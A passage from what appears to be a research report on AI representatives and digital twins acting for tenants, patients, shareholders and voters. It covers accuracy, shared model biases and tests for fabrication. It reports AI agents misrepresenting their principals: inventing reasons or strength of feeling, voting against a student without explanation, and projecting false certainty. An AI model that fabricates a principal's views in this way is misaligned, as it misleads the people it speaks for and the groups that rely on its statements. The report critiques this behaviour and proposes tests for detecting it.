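Earp and colleagues also cite an interview study in which a model predicted people's views with "about 85%" accuracy, and say that this approaches people's own consistency. The figure matches the one from Park and colleagues, which is already measured relative to people's own consistency. The twins' raw accuracy in that study was 69%, so a hospital that expected 85 correct predictions out of 100 would be expecting too many.

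For now, researchers test medical predictors on imagined illnesses, the same way they test relatives. As a more realistic supplement, Earp and colleagues suggest that researchers find people who are close to losing the capacity to decide, ask them what they want, and compare their answers with predictions made only from older data. Some of these patients would recover, and researchers could then ask them again. Even this would not be conclusive, because an illness can change what a person wants.

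### What makes the predictions better

Giving models more of a person's earlier answers improves accuracy, but slowly. Kinzinger and Hartmann started with 38 demographic facts and added the other 728 answers in four equal batches. Averaged over their models and methods, accuracy rose by 5.2 points in total. The first 182 answers did not improve it, the next two batches added 4.3 points, and the last added about one. The correlation also grew most in those two middle batches. It made no difference whether the early batches contained the questions that divided people most or a random selection.

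The full record helped most on the questions where the tenant would need it. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the hidden questions by how well the model answered them without personal information. Adding the full record raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the easiest third and 8.6 points on the hardest third, where people's answers most often differed from the default.

Summaries lose some of this benefit. With the full record, every model in the German test was more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a written summary, in one case by nearly ten points. One participant had chosen the lowest of six options, "Does not apply at all", when asked about getting annoyed when others draw attention away from her. The summary said only that she does not get annoyed. A summary of the tenant's record could also shorten "opposes landlord inspections inside the flats" to "opposes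 inspections", omitting "inside the flats", which may matter for a question about a hallway.

Giving a model the right survey answers can matter more than giving it all of them. Zhang and Ma's twins predicted personality almost as well from a selection of relevant answers as from the whole record, and occasionally better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, August 2026) automates this selection and tests it on the shopping task from *Twin-2K-500*. A language model first read the shopping questions and suggested six traits that might affect what people buy, then searched each person's survey for answers related to them. The researchers kept a trait only if adding those answers made predictions more accurate for a trial group of 20 people and 20 products.

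Two traits remained, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, and the evidence for both came from seven survey questions. Deng and colleagues also gave the model a rule for when each trait should affect its prediction. They then tested the method on 30 new people and 20 new products, and compared the predictions with the answers people gave on two occasions. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% on the first set of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% on the second. People's own answers matched across the two occasions 85.0% of the time, more than 20 points above the model's improved accuracy.

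This was one task with a small sample, and the method learned from other people's answers to similar shopping questions. To use it for the tenant, a developer would need other tenants' answers to questions like the one about cameras. The result still suggests that seven relevant answers can be more useful than hundreds that the model has to sort through itself.

Larger models brought little or no improvement. Deng and colleagues gave the full survey to GPT-5.4 and two other models, and none did better than the small model with its seven answers. The best of Zhang and Ma's six models scored 72.0% on the 17 original tasks, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4.1-mini in May 2025. Many of the models in these studies were small or cheap versions, and none is among the strongest available in December 2026, so a larger improvement may already be possible. But even a stronger model can't infer a person's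 view on cameras from a record that contains no evidence of it.

How a developer organises the record has a smaller effect. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (November 2026), Ye, Deng and Candogan had a model divide each person's answers into three profiles, covering background, decision-making and values. Among 100 people, using these profiles instead of the full survey improved accuracy by 1.3 points with one simulator and 1.2 with another. Most of the gain came from the values profile. The gain also came largely from the shopping task, and only one of the two overall gains remained statistically significant when every task counted equally.

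Ye and colleagues also varied how far the model could go beyond what people had said. In the strictest version, it could use only direct evidence. In the loosest, its instructions for the decision profile were to "infer aggressively" from every available signal and explain its reasoning. The additional inferences did not reliably improve accuracy. If the tenant's AI turned her objection to inspections into "a very private person", these results give no reason to expect its predictions to improve, and her record would contain a description she never gave of herself.

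## What happens when AI representatives take part in group decisions?

A test of a digital twin compares its answers with one person's. At a meeting, the tenant's AI also has to argue, respond to proposals and perhaps bargain, and her building then combines its vote with everybody else's. An AI that guesses her views fairly well could still get her a worse result than she would have got in person, and forty such AIs could together produce a decision that most of the tenants oppose.

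### Judging a representative by the outcome

Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a standard made for groups. A representative is good if the group reaches an equally good outcome with it as with the person. In simplified form, they calculate

gap = | average value of the outcome with the person − average value with the AI |

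and take the largest gap across a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. They use averages because neither people nor models respond in exactly the same way each time.

In one respect, this is easier for an AI than copying the person's words. The tenant might say that she doesn't want to be on film in her dressing gown, while her AI says that she would rather not be recorded in the hallway. The difference doesn't matter if the meeting would do the same thing after either sentence.

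The outcome test is stricter in another respect, because small differences can grow as a discussion goes on. Suppose the AI reproduces her opening statement almost exactly but omits "unless the tenants' association keeps the footage". A neighbour drafts a compromise without that condition, everyone else responds to the draft, and the residents end up voting on something she never wanted. The AI's first message would still score well as a copy. A perfect copy also passes the outcome test, as Jarrett and colleagues prove, but a near copy may not.

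The definition needs a range of procedures because a single one can hide an AI's mistakes. If cameras win by thirty votes to ten, the tenant's AI could vote the wrong way without changing the result, and a test that used only that meeting would rate it as perfect. A procedure in which hers was the deciding vote would expose the mistake. Even so, an AI could pass while inventing her reasons, as long as the invention never affected a decision, and her neighbours would still believe she had said something she hadn't.

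Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of British groups of three to five people discussing questions such as whether to tax large fortunes. In each discussion, each person wrote an opinion, a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on 1,332 of these discussions to write the criticisms. They then reran the revision in 330 others, replacing one person's criticism or everyone's with the AI's version.

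One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model wrote much the same thing. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". When untrained models wrote the criticisms, the revised statements suited the participants significantly less. When trained models wrote them, the statements suited participants little or no less, even if AI replaced every participant's criticism.

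The result is less encouraging for the tenant than it sounds, because the AI wrote only the criticism, and its prompt included the person's own opinion on the question under discussion. The tenant's AI has no record of her opinion on cameras. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing one person's criticism made little difference, whoever wrote the replacement. Another language model, rather than the participants, judged how well the new statements suited them. Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for simulating discussions and do not recommend using them in place of people in real ones.

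### Opinions written while the principal is away

On the public platform described in *Habermolt*, agents join real debates without their users present. An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns as notes. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those it judges it has enough notes for. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the consensus statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The user can also pick a debate and answer questions on its topic before the agent joins, and can later correct anything the agent has written.

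The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction. They did not check the opinions against what users would have written themselves.

| How the opinion was produced | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| By an agent on the platform, from its notes | 0.745 | 766 |
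| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had notes that the researchers counted as substantial, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Opinions written from longer notes were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others in the same debate.

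The most likely explanation is that the agents filled the gaps in their notes with the model's default opinions. Agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider variety of models, yet their opinions were just as similar, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model.

But similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. Two opinions can open with the same phrase and reach opposite conclusions, and people who sign up for such a platform may really agree about technical safety governance. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who completed one may have already held stronger or more unusual views. Variety would not prove accuracy either, because an AI that gave every user a random opinion would also produce a varied debate.

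User corrections could have settled some of this, but users made very few. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one, even though the platform sends a weekly email about the action most likely to have misrepresented the user. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects its future opinions but not those it has already contributed to other debates, so the more opinions an agent contributes, the more mistakes its user is left to find.

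The platform also fills in some missing opinions itself. When someone proposes a new consensus statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent reviews it. This lets the count continue, but it attributes a lukewarm opinion to the user about a statement that neither she nor her AI has read.

The winning statements tend to be vague. Two language models rated how easily someone could act on them, giving an average of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the tenant's building, "Hallways should be safe and respect residents' privacy" might beat every other statement without settling the question of cameras.

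In July 2026, two of the platform's builders, Low and Duys, argued in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that if people never come back to correct their agents, the agents stop representing them and come to reflect the company that made the underlying model. To an outsider, the process would still look like wide participation.

### Who is satisfied, and who gets their way

In a study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans each tried three procedures for dividing budgets and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Their ratings averaged 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves and 6.9 when they sent an AI representative. How accurate they thought the representative was explained little of this gap. Ratings averaged 6.1 for the third procedure, in which a single AI interviewed them and then wrote the budget without any discussion.

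Those who took part in person, however, debated four AI agents playing invented characters rather than other people, and one participant complained that it was hard to keep up. When the researchers asked participants whether they would rather send an agent or discuss the matter with other humans, they were evenly split. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the tenant would miss by skipping a meeting with her actual neighbours.

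Anthis and colleagues report that, on a separate questionnaire, AI representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between people using the single AI and people taking part themselves. On the ten-point rating, they closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or a little over half. Participants rated the two kinds of discussion about equally fair.

They also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of this change would probably have happened without a debate, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. The similar averages therefore don't show that people can get most of the benefit of a debate without attending it.

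To find out what makes an agent influential, the researchers ran thousands of discussions in which language models played the people as well as their representatives. They scored each result by how closely the group's budget matched the one the represented character wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If the tenant would spend 70% of a security budget on locks and 30% on cameras, and the meeting splits it evenly, each share differs by 20 percentage points and the similarity is 80.

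In 6,000 discussions among agents running on Google's Gemini models, the similarity between a character's wishes and the group's budget averaged 75.0. It averaged 68.8 when the researchers compared the same characters' wishes with budgets from groups in which they had no agent, so having a representative raised similarity by about six points. Several settings unrelated to the merits of a character's view also affected similarity.

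| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages ten words longer | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Speaking one place later in each round | 0.44 |
| Stating the character's preferred figures | 2.45 |

These small effects add up. The instructions on length ranged from about 5 to 100 words. If the effect is steady over that range, the wordiest agents gained about 3.4 points more than the tersest, which is more than half the gain from having a representative at all. The least cooperative agents gained about three points more than the most cooperative. Exaggerating the character's figures worked no better than stating them honestly.

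A companion experiment with models from five companies found the same effects of length and stubbornness. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, so two tenants with identical views could have unequal influence if their agents ran on different models.

No real person took part in these discussions, and a language model wrote the final budgets. A human chairman might find a stubborn, long-winded AI irritating and concede less to it. If every tenant chose the same settings, they might also lose the advantage and only make the meeting longer. But somebody has to choose the settings, and the tenant has never said how hard she wants her AI to push on cameras. If it refuses to compromise on them when she hardly cares, it fabricates the strength of her feeling just as much as if it had said she cared a lot.

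### Votes without priorities

Company votes are convenient for studying this, because shareholders are regularly asked to vote on yes-or-no proposals and most of them don't. Fund managers usually vote on behalf of people who invest through funds. When the fund company Vanguard offered some of its investors a say, only 2% of those eligible signed up. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest training an AI on each investor's preferences and checking its predictions against the investor's real votes. They leave open whether such AIs could also reproduce what shareholders would decide after talking to one another.

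*Training AI to Govern for Us*, which a Stanford instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a small trial in the instructor's class in 2026. Thirty undergraduates first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would be used to test AI agents. Each student then trained an agent by talking with it, and the agents voted on the same proposals. On average, the agents' votes matched their students' 62% of the time.

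Two agents each matched their student on all ten votes. One student noticed her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten questions it expected her to find hard. The other told his agent to argue with his answers. The article estimates the chance of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had voted by coin toss, and suggests these two ways of training are promising.

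But nobody thinks the agents were tossing coins. An agent with a 62% chance of being right on each vote gets all ten with probability

0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084

or about 1 in 119. Among thirty such agents, the chance of at least two perfect scores is about 1 in 40. That is still unusual, but it assumes that every agent was equally good. Suppose instead that ten of them were right 80% of the time and the other twenty 53% of the time, which also averages 62%. The chance of two or more perfect scores is then about three in ten.

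Some agents could easily have had that kind of advantage without better training. If a student happened to share the model's default on all ten proposals, her agent would get a perfect score even if it had learned nothing about her. The article doesn't report how an untrained agent would have scored, and its suggestion about the two students' methods still needs the repeated tests the article calls for.

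The following week the students' agents met in a mock legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent started with a hundred tokens and could buy or sell votes, and the software enforced every deal. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but not intervene.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said he would have wanted this, though the article acknowledges it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against its student on every proposal and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way.

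Almost none of the agents had information on what their students cared about enough to fight for, or what they would give up in exchange. Ten correct yes-or-no predictions would not have provided it. The tenant's record has the same gap. Suppose a neighbour offers to support longer quiet hours if the tenant's AI votes for cameras. Her record shows that she supports quiet hours, but whether the trade is good for her depends on how much she minds cameras compared with noise, which the record doesn't show. To accept or refuse the trade on her behalf, the AI has to make up that comparison.

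### When the errors lean the same way

When an AI's mistakes about individual people come from a shared model default, they can all shift the group's total in the same direction, and adding more people then doesn't help. Mistakes in opposite directions do cancel out, such as when an AI wrongly records one tenant as a yes and another as a no.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a simple model of how this happens. An AI starts from a prior, μ, which is its general idea of what people want. After its principal has told it something about her own preference, θ, the position it expresses is on average

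λθ + (1 − λ)μ

The weight λ runs from 0, when a person has told her AI nothing, to 1, when she has told it everything. The group's decision is the average of the positions the AIs express.

Suppose the tenant would put cameras in 20% of the hallways and a neighbour would put them in 40%. If they decided in person, they would settle on 30%. If each instead sends an AI with a prior of 60% and a λ of one half, the AIs propose 40% and 50%, and the decision is 45%, more than either of them wanted. Adding a thousand tenants with similar views would not bring it down. The errors cancel only if people's real preferences are evenly spread around the prior.

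Chen and colleagues also ask how much people would tell their AIs, given that explaining oneself takes effort. Someone whose views are close to the prior has little reason to say anything, so the explaining is left to people whose views differ from it. Two people on opposite sides of the prior tell their AIs more, because each wants to keep the other from shifting the decision. Two people on the same side tend to leave the explaining to each other. This is unfortunate, because the errors add up when everyone is on the same side.

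In a yes-or-no vote, even a slight tilt can change the winner. Imagine that a million tenants in a city vote through AIs on whether landlords must install hallway cameras, and that 48% of them are really in favour. If each AI has a 30% chance of getting its principal's vote wrong, whichever way she leans, the expected share of yes votes is

0.48 × 0.7 + 0.52 × 0.3 = 0.492

or 49.2%. Three votes in ten are wrong and the majority is still right. An error rate of 30% is realistic, since twins built from two-hour interviews were wrong about as often on a national survey of attitudes. Now add a shared tilt that moves another two points of the vote from no to yes. The count becomes 51.2% and the cameras go in against the wishes of most tenants.

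The random errors also shrank the distance from a tie from 2 points to 0.8, so a shared tilt of one point would then have been enough to flip the result. An accuracy test would hardly show the difference, because a two-point tilt lowers the share of correct votes by at most two points, from 70% to 68%.

Random errors failed to overturn the majority only because there were so many voters. Chance typically moves the result by about 0.05 points with a million voters, but by about seven points in a building of forty tenants, where random errors could easily reverse a vote this close even without any tilt. Asking the AIs to act as trustees would probably add to the tilt, since the trustee votes that Fulay and colleagues collected on contested policies moved towards each model's default.

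Shared errors also turn up in predictions about real voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave models short profiles of Americans who had reported voting for one of the two main presidential candidates. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted about 85% of 5,141 votes correctly, but its total for the two candidates was off by 3.1 points. In each election they studied, the model gave the same answer all five times it was asked for more than 99% of voters, so taking the majority of its answers preserved its mistakes.

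The errors were larger within groups. Claude's predictions for 2020 put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, which made the difference between the sexes more than three times its real size. For 2016, errors of about nine points in opposite directions almost cancelled, so the overall total was off by only 0.1 points. A tester who looked only at that total would have thought the predictions were accurate, but the same errors may not cancel in a building where most of the tenants are women.

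Instructing the model to be fair could increase its largest errors. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its largest error for any such group in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though that group had only 89 people. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% with almost no effect on accuracy, but leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups.

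Some ways of counting votes can reduce the effect of inaccurate AI ballots on the result. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used AI to imitate voters in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents had chosen local projects to fund from a public budget. The AI ballots agreed with the real ones only about 6% on average, on the researchers' measure, but the winning projects agreed about 70% on average under two counting rules designed for proportional representation. One of them, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. The more common method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, produced considerably lower agreement.

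Majumdar and colleagues see this as a reason to adopt proportional rules if AIs are going to vote. They attribute the result to the voting rule rather than to the AIs' accuracy. Under equal shares, cheap projects need very little support to win, so many of the same ones win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same even with 80% of the voters removed. Outcomes under this rule can therefore also withstand many wrong guesses about how people would vote. In a single vote on hallway cameras in an evenly divided building, a few wrong guesses could change the result.

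## When is an extrapolation faithful, and when is it fabrication?

An AI representative extrapolates faithfully when its principal's record supports the answer it gives, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose the tenant had opposed every camera her landlord ever proposed. An AI that predicted she would oppose the next one would be extrapolating faithfully, even if she had changed her mind that morning. If the AI instead tossed a coin and reported that she opposes cameras, it would be fabricating her answer, even if she did oppose them. Somebody has to be able to check whether her record supports the answer.

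Five tests could help distinguish faithful extrapolation from fabrication. One is whether the prediction rests on the person's own reasons, which ethicists debating software for unconscious patients have proposed as a requirement. Another is whether the person endorses what the AI says for them, which designers of AI agents often check. The other three are this report's own synthesis. Researchers already compare digital twins with base rates and study how models react to a change of wording, but mostly to grade a whole system. Two of the tests use these methods to judge a single answer, and the third replaces one person's record with another's.

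### Checking whether her record did anything

In the swap test, a developer asks the AI the same question with the tenant's record and then with a neighbour's. Answers can vary from run to run, so the developer might repeat each version twenty times and compare the votes. If the AI votes no 18 times out of 20 with either record, it is giving its default or the base rate, and the words "she opposes" are misleading.

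An accuracy score can hide fabrication. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help build agents to speak for them on household energy. The agents matched the participants best on questions where the participants mostly agreed with one another, and Fell writes that alignment "was better when the agent description mattered less".

Failing the swap test doesn't make an answer false. An AI would say of any tenant that she wants the fire alarms to work, and it would be right. Passing is also less reassuring than it looks. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, the tenant's three answers favoured security and privacy equally, so with even priors the forecast of a yes stayed at 0.55. Now give the AI the record of a neighbour who also opposes inspections and supports quiet hours but doesn't want a new lock. The probability that this neighbour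 puts security first is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

and the forecast falls to 0.34. Swapping the records reverses the vote, although the tenant's own record contributed nothing to hers. The developer therefore also needs a run with an empty record, which would give 0.55 again and expose the problem. It also helps to pick a neighbour of the same age, schooling and politics, because otherwise the answer may change only through a stereotype.

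The base-rate test asks whether the AI predicts this tenant better than a rule that always picks the most common answer. For a single person, a fair test needs a lot of hidden answers. Suppose the AI is right and the rule wrong on 20% of questions, and the reverse happens on 10%. The AI is ahead by 10 points, but that lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about

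n = 4 × (0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²) / 0.10² = 116

questions. The tenant has answered three. A developer could more easily show that the AI beats the base rate for tenants in general, but that average would not establish that it does so for her.

This test is also unfair to typical people. If a tenant sides with the majority on everything, even an AI that knows her perfectly can't get more of her answers right than the rule does.

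In the rewording test, the AI answers the camera question in several wordings that mean the same thing. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, whom Earp and colleagues quote, warns that a prompt's politeness or wording can substantially affect how a model performs. If the AI votes no on "Should we install cameras?" and yes on "Do you support installing cameras?", its vote depends on the phrasing rather than the tenant's views.

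A stable answer is weak evidence of the tenant's view, since a model's default answer can also be very stable. Instability isn't always a fault either, since the tenant's own answer may depend on how somebody asks, and an AI that imitated her well would vary in the same way. Earp and colleagues mention combining a model's answers to several wordings to reduce the effect of wording. That would produce one steady answer, but the developer should keep the separate answers too, because a model that splits six to four over ten wordings has a much weaker basis for its answer than one that gives the same answer every time.

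### Predicting what a patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive setting out the treatment she would want, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have chosen.

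The patient preference predictor, Annette Rid and David Wendler's statistical model, would estimate S's choice from what people like her said in a survey. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists three roles Rid and Wendler imagined for this estimate. It could inform a discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless a surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

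Suppose that, according to the model, most women like S would refuse further feeding, and that S would in fact refuse it too. Critics object that the doctors would still be acting on other women's choices. On the strictest view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, a decision for S should draw only on the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have. The model's prediction would usually fail this test, since few people refuse treatment because most others of their age and sex would.

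In 2018, Sharadin compared the problem to one in law. In the legal example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator probably sneaked in, yet most people think a court should not find him liable on that figure alone, because it is not evidence about him in particular. Sharadin argued that anyone troubled by such a verdict should also be troubled by the predictor. Jakob Mainz adds that patients may care how others work out their wishes, as well as which treatment they get.

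Most people seem willing to accept the statistics. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part in the decision if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Insisting on the patient's own reasons would deny the majority a tool they had said they wanted. Mainz's point is decisive for the 15.2%, because using the predictor would go against the one relevant preference they had expressed.

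Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient may not see those decisions as the patient's. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using a tool that predicts patients' preferences, provided that it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Interviewees commonly thought that surrogates should determine how to decide, whatever the patient would have preferred.

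Earp and colleagues proposed their personalised predictor in 2024 to answer the objection about reasons. They would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, posts, medical records and perhaps her choices in games that make players trade one value against another. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. It might estimate a high chance that S would want the feeding to continue, even though most similar women would not.

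The proposal drew fifteen replies in one journal. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and that this takes long personal experience of her. They also warned that a fine-tuned model could default to the most common view in its original training data. Other critics doubted that social media posts were reliable material, since people often use them to show their lives as they want others to see them.

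In their April 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues doubt that a predictor has to understand anything. A relative who knows that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma if he had less than a 25% chance of a full recovery can use that knowledge without seeing why he would choose that figure. They add that a model can offer reasons for people to examine. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of a friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke.

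The email is the most persuasive part of the reply, because John's family can read it and argue about what he meant. But a language model can find a reason to fit almost any prediction, and the email may not have influenced the prediction at all. A developer could check by removing the email and running the prediction again. If the answer stays the same, either the model is using other evidence of the same kind, or it would have given the same answer without any evidence of John's view. The developer can test this by removing the other evidence too.

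Earp and colleagues treat the model's falling back on its default answers as a technical problem, which developers could address by giving the patient's own material more weight in training. That might work, but default answers have persisted in many tests of digital twins, and nobody at S's bedside could tell from the answer alone whether it was a default. Some critics had asked for certainty that a prediction matches the patient's wishes, and Earp and colleagues reasonably reply that no human surrogate could offer that either.

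In reply to a question from Ben Schwan, Earp and colleagues concede that, like Phillips and Wendler, they want the choice that best fits the patient's values, even if she would have chosen something else. This makes the reasons test harder to apply, because somebody has to sort her reasons into those that express her values and those that don't. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour alone is not enough to do this.

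An AI can also identify a person's reasons correctly and still get their verdict wrong. One of Fell's participants opposed an energy proposal because, without safeguards, a sick child might not be able to keep warm. The participant's agent also favored strong safeguards but supported the proposal.

Funer and Hempeler object to relying on predictions for a different reason. They rank what a patient has expressed above what others infer, and both above a judgment of her best interests. An expressed wish is better evidence, but they think it is also more than evidence, and they quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for whom advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing a directive is making a decision, like casting a vote, whereas an email about a friend's father is only evidence of what its writer would decide.

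Funer and Hempeler would therefore like AI to help more people write directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouraging people to do so have had little success. Both can be right, since S collapsed at 26 and few people that age would have written a directive, no matter how good the software was.

### Agreeing with an answer one never gave

If the principal is awake and reachable, we can test an extrapolation by showing her the AI's statement and asking whether she endorses it, but Fell's study gives some reason to distrust her answer. A language model first turned each participant's survey answers into a written description. In an interview planned to last an hour, the participant corrected the description and saw how an agent using it answered three questions about energy. When an answer was badly off, the researcher revised the description using the participant's comments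 and tried again. Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered a new set of questions.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. The agents' new answers were much less impressive, with some agents agreeing with their principals on almost everything and others on almost nothing. One question, on a topic that had not come up in the interviews, was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the principal against.

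Participants had not seen this comparison when they rated their agents. They had seen answers that were good from the start or that they had helped to improve. Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine" and suggests that people may also be fond of things they helped to make. The study can't show that helping to make an agent caused the trust, because no control group received ready-made agents, and twelve people are too few to show how common overtrust is. The topics were also unfamiliar, so some participants might have answered differently on another day, and some mismatches may not have been the agent's mistake.

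Some participants came to agree with their agent. One supported a discount that would depend on when people used electricity, partly to discourage them from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent stressed how hard it is for some households to change their routines, and the participant then said that it had captured "everything that I would want". Perhaps the agent had persuaded the participant, or perhaps the kinder answer was more pleasant to claim as their own. Either way, the endorsement doesn't show that the participant held this view before the agent answered.

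People will even defend choices they didn't make. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

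Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later tried the same method with moral opinions. In their 2012 experiment, a paper questionnaire secretly reversed the wording of two statements after people had rated them. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic, a question similar to the one about hallway cameras.

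These participants thought they were looking at their own answers. The tenant would know that an AI had written the statement, which may make her more careful. She might be less careful if she found "opposes cameras" in her settings six months later, among things she had said.

A better test would ask for her view before showing her the AI's. Another would be a line-up, where the tenant reads five unsigned statements about cameras, one based on her record and four on her neighbours', and picks her own. By guessing, she would be right a fifth of the time. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students personality sketches that seemed individual, and they rated them highly accurate, although every student had received the same text. In a line-up, they could not have told their own sketch from the others. However, a line-up would be unfair to a tenant who shares her neighbours' views,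 and a principal may also reject a true description because it is unflattering.

Endorsement has one advantage over the other tests in that it can turn a guess into a decision. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for someone to edit and approve while they are still able to. If S had carefully read and signed such a draft, its contents would have been her choice, whatever the software had based them on. Choice blindness is a reason to have people answer a few of the questions unaided first, so that a doctor can see whether they corrected the draft or just signed it.

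### How a correct vote can carry a false story

Fabrication comes in degrees. Suppose the AI votes no on cameras, as the tenant would have. It could still tell the meeting any of the following.

| Statement | What it adds to her record |
|---|---|
| "She hasn't mentioned cameras. She opposed inspections inside the flats and asked for a new lock." | Nothing |
| "She would probably vote no, but this is a guess." | A prediction, presented as one |
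| "She opposes cameras." | A view |
| "She opposes cameras because she values her privacy." | A view and a reason |
| "She strongly opposes cameras because she values her privacy." | A view, a reason and a strength of feeling |
| "Her last landlord filmed her coming home, and she never felt safe there again." | An event in her life |

Each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Say there is a 70% chance that she opposes cameras, a 50% chance that privacy is her reason if she does, and a 40% chance that she feels strongly if both are true. The chance that the whole of the second-longest claim about her is true, with its view, reason and strength, is

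0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

yet it will probably sound more convincing to her neighbours than a bare "no".

An invented reason can also harm her in practice. If the neighbours hear that she is worried about privacy, they may offer to delete the footage every night and consider her objection dealt with. If her real concern was the cost, the AI voted correctly, but the reason it invented may lead the neighbours to dismiss her objection without addressing it.

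False certainty is probably the easiest of these faults to overlook. When asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, Fell's agents never chose "neither", though their principals sometimes did, and the agents were more likely to take a strong position. One participant was evenly torn about letting companies limit a household's power in return for a discount. Her agent answered that this should be allowed if people could opt out, and she complained that it had not captured her reluctance. Reporting a 55% forecast as a plain "yes" likewise hides how uncertain the answer is.

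A borrowed story is worse. She might adopt the view that her AI attributed to her, or even the reason, but her agreement can't change whether her last landlord filmed her. The model may also get such details from other people instead of inventing them. One version of the personalised predictor would learn partly from what relatives say about a patient. If it then spoke as S, it could present her husband's belief about her as her own memory.

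### A tenant, a patient and a dead man

The tenant's AI can't truthfully report a view on cameras. Its forecast of her vote is the same with her record as without it. The record contains reasons for either vote, but the AI would have to decide for itself which she finds stronger. Judging by what people have accepted in experiments, she might well agree with a good paragraph for either side. Saying "She opposes cameras" or "She supports cameras" would therefore be fabrication, even if it turned out to match her answer.

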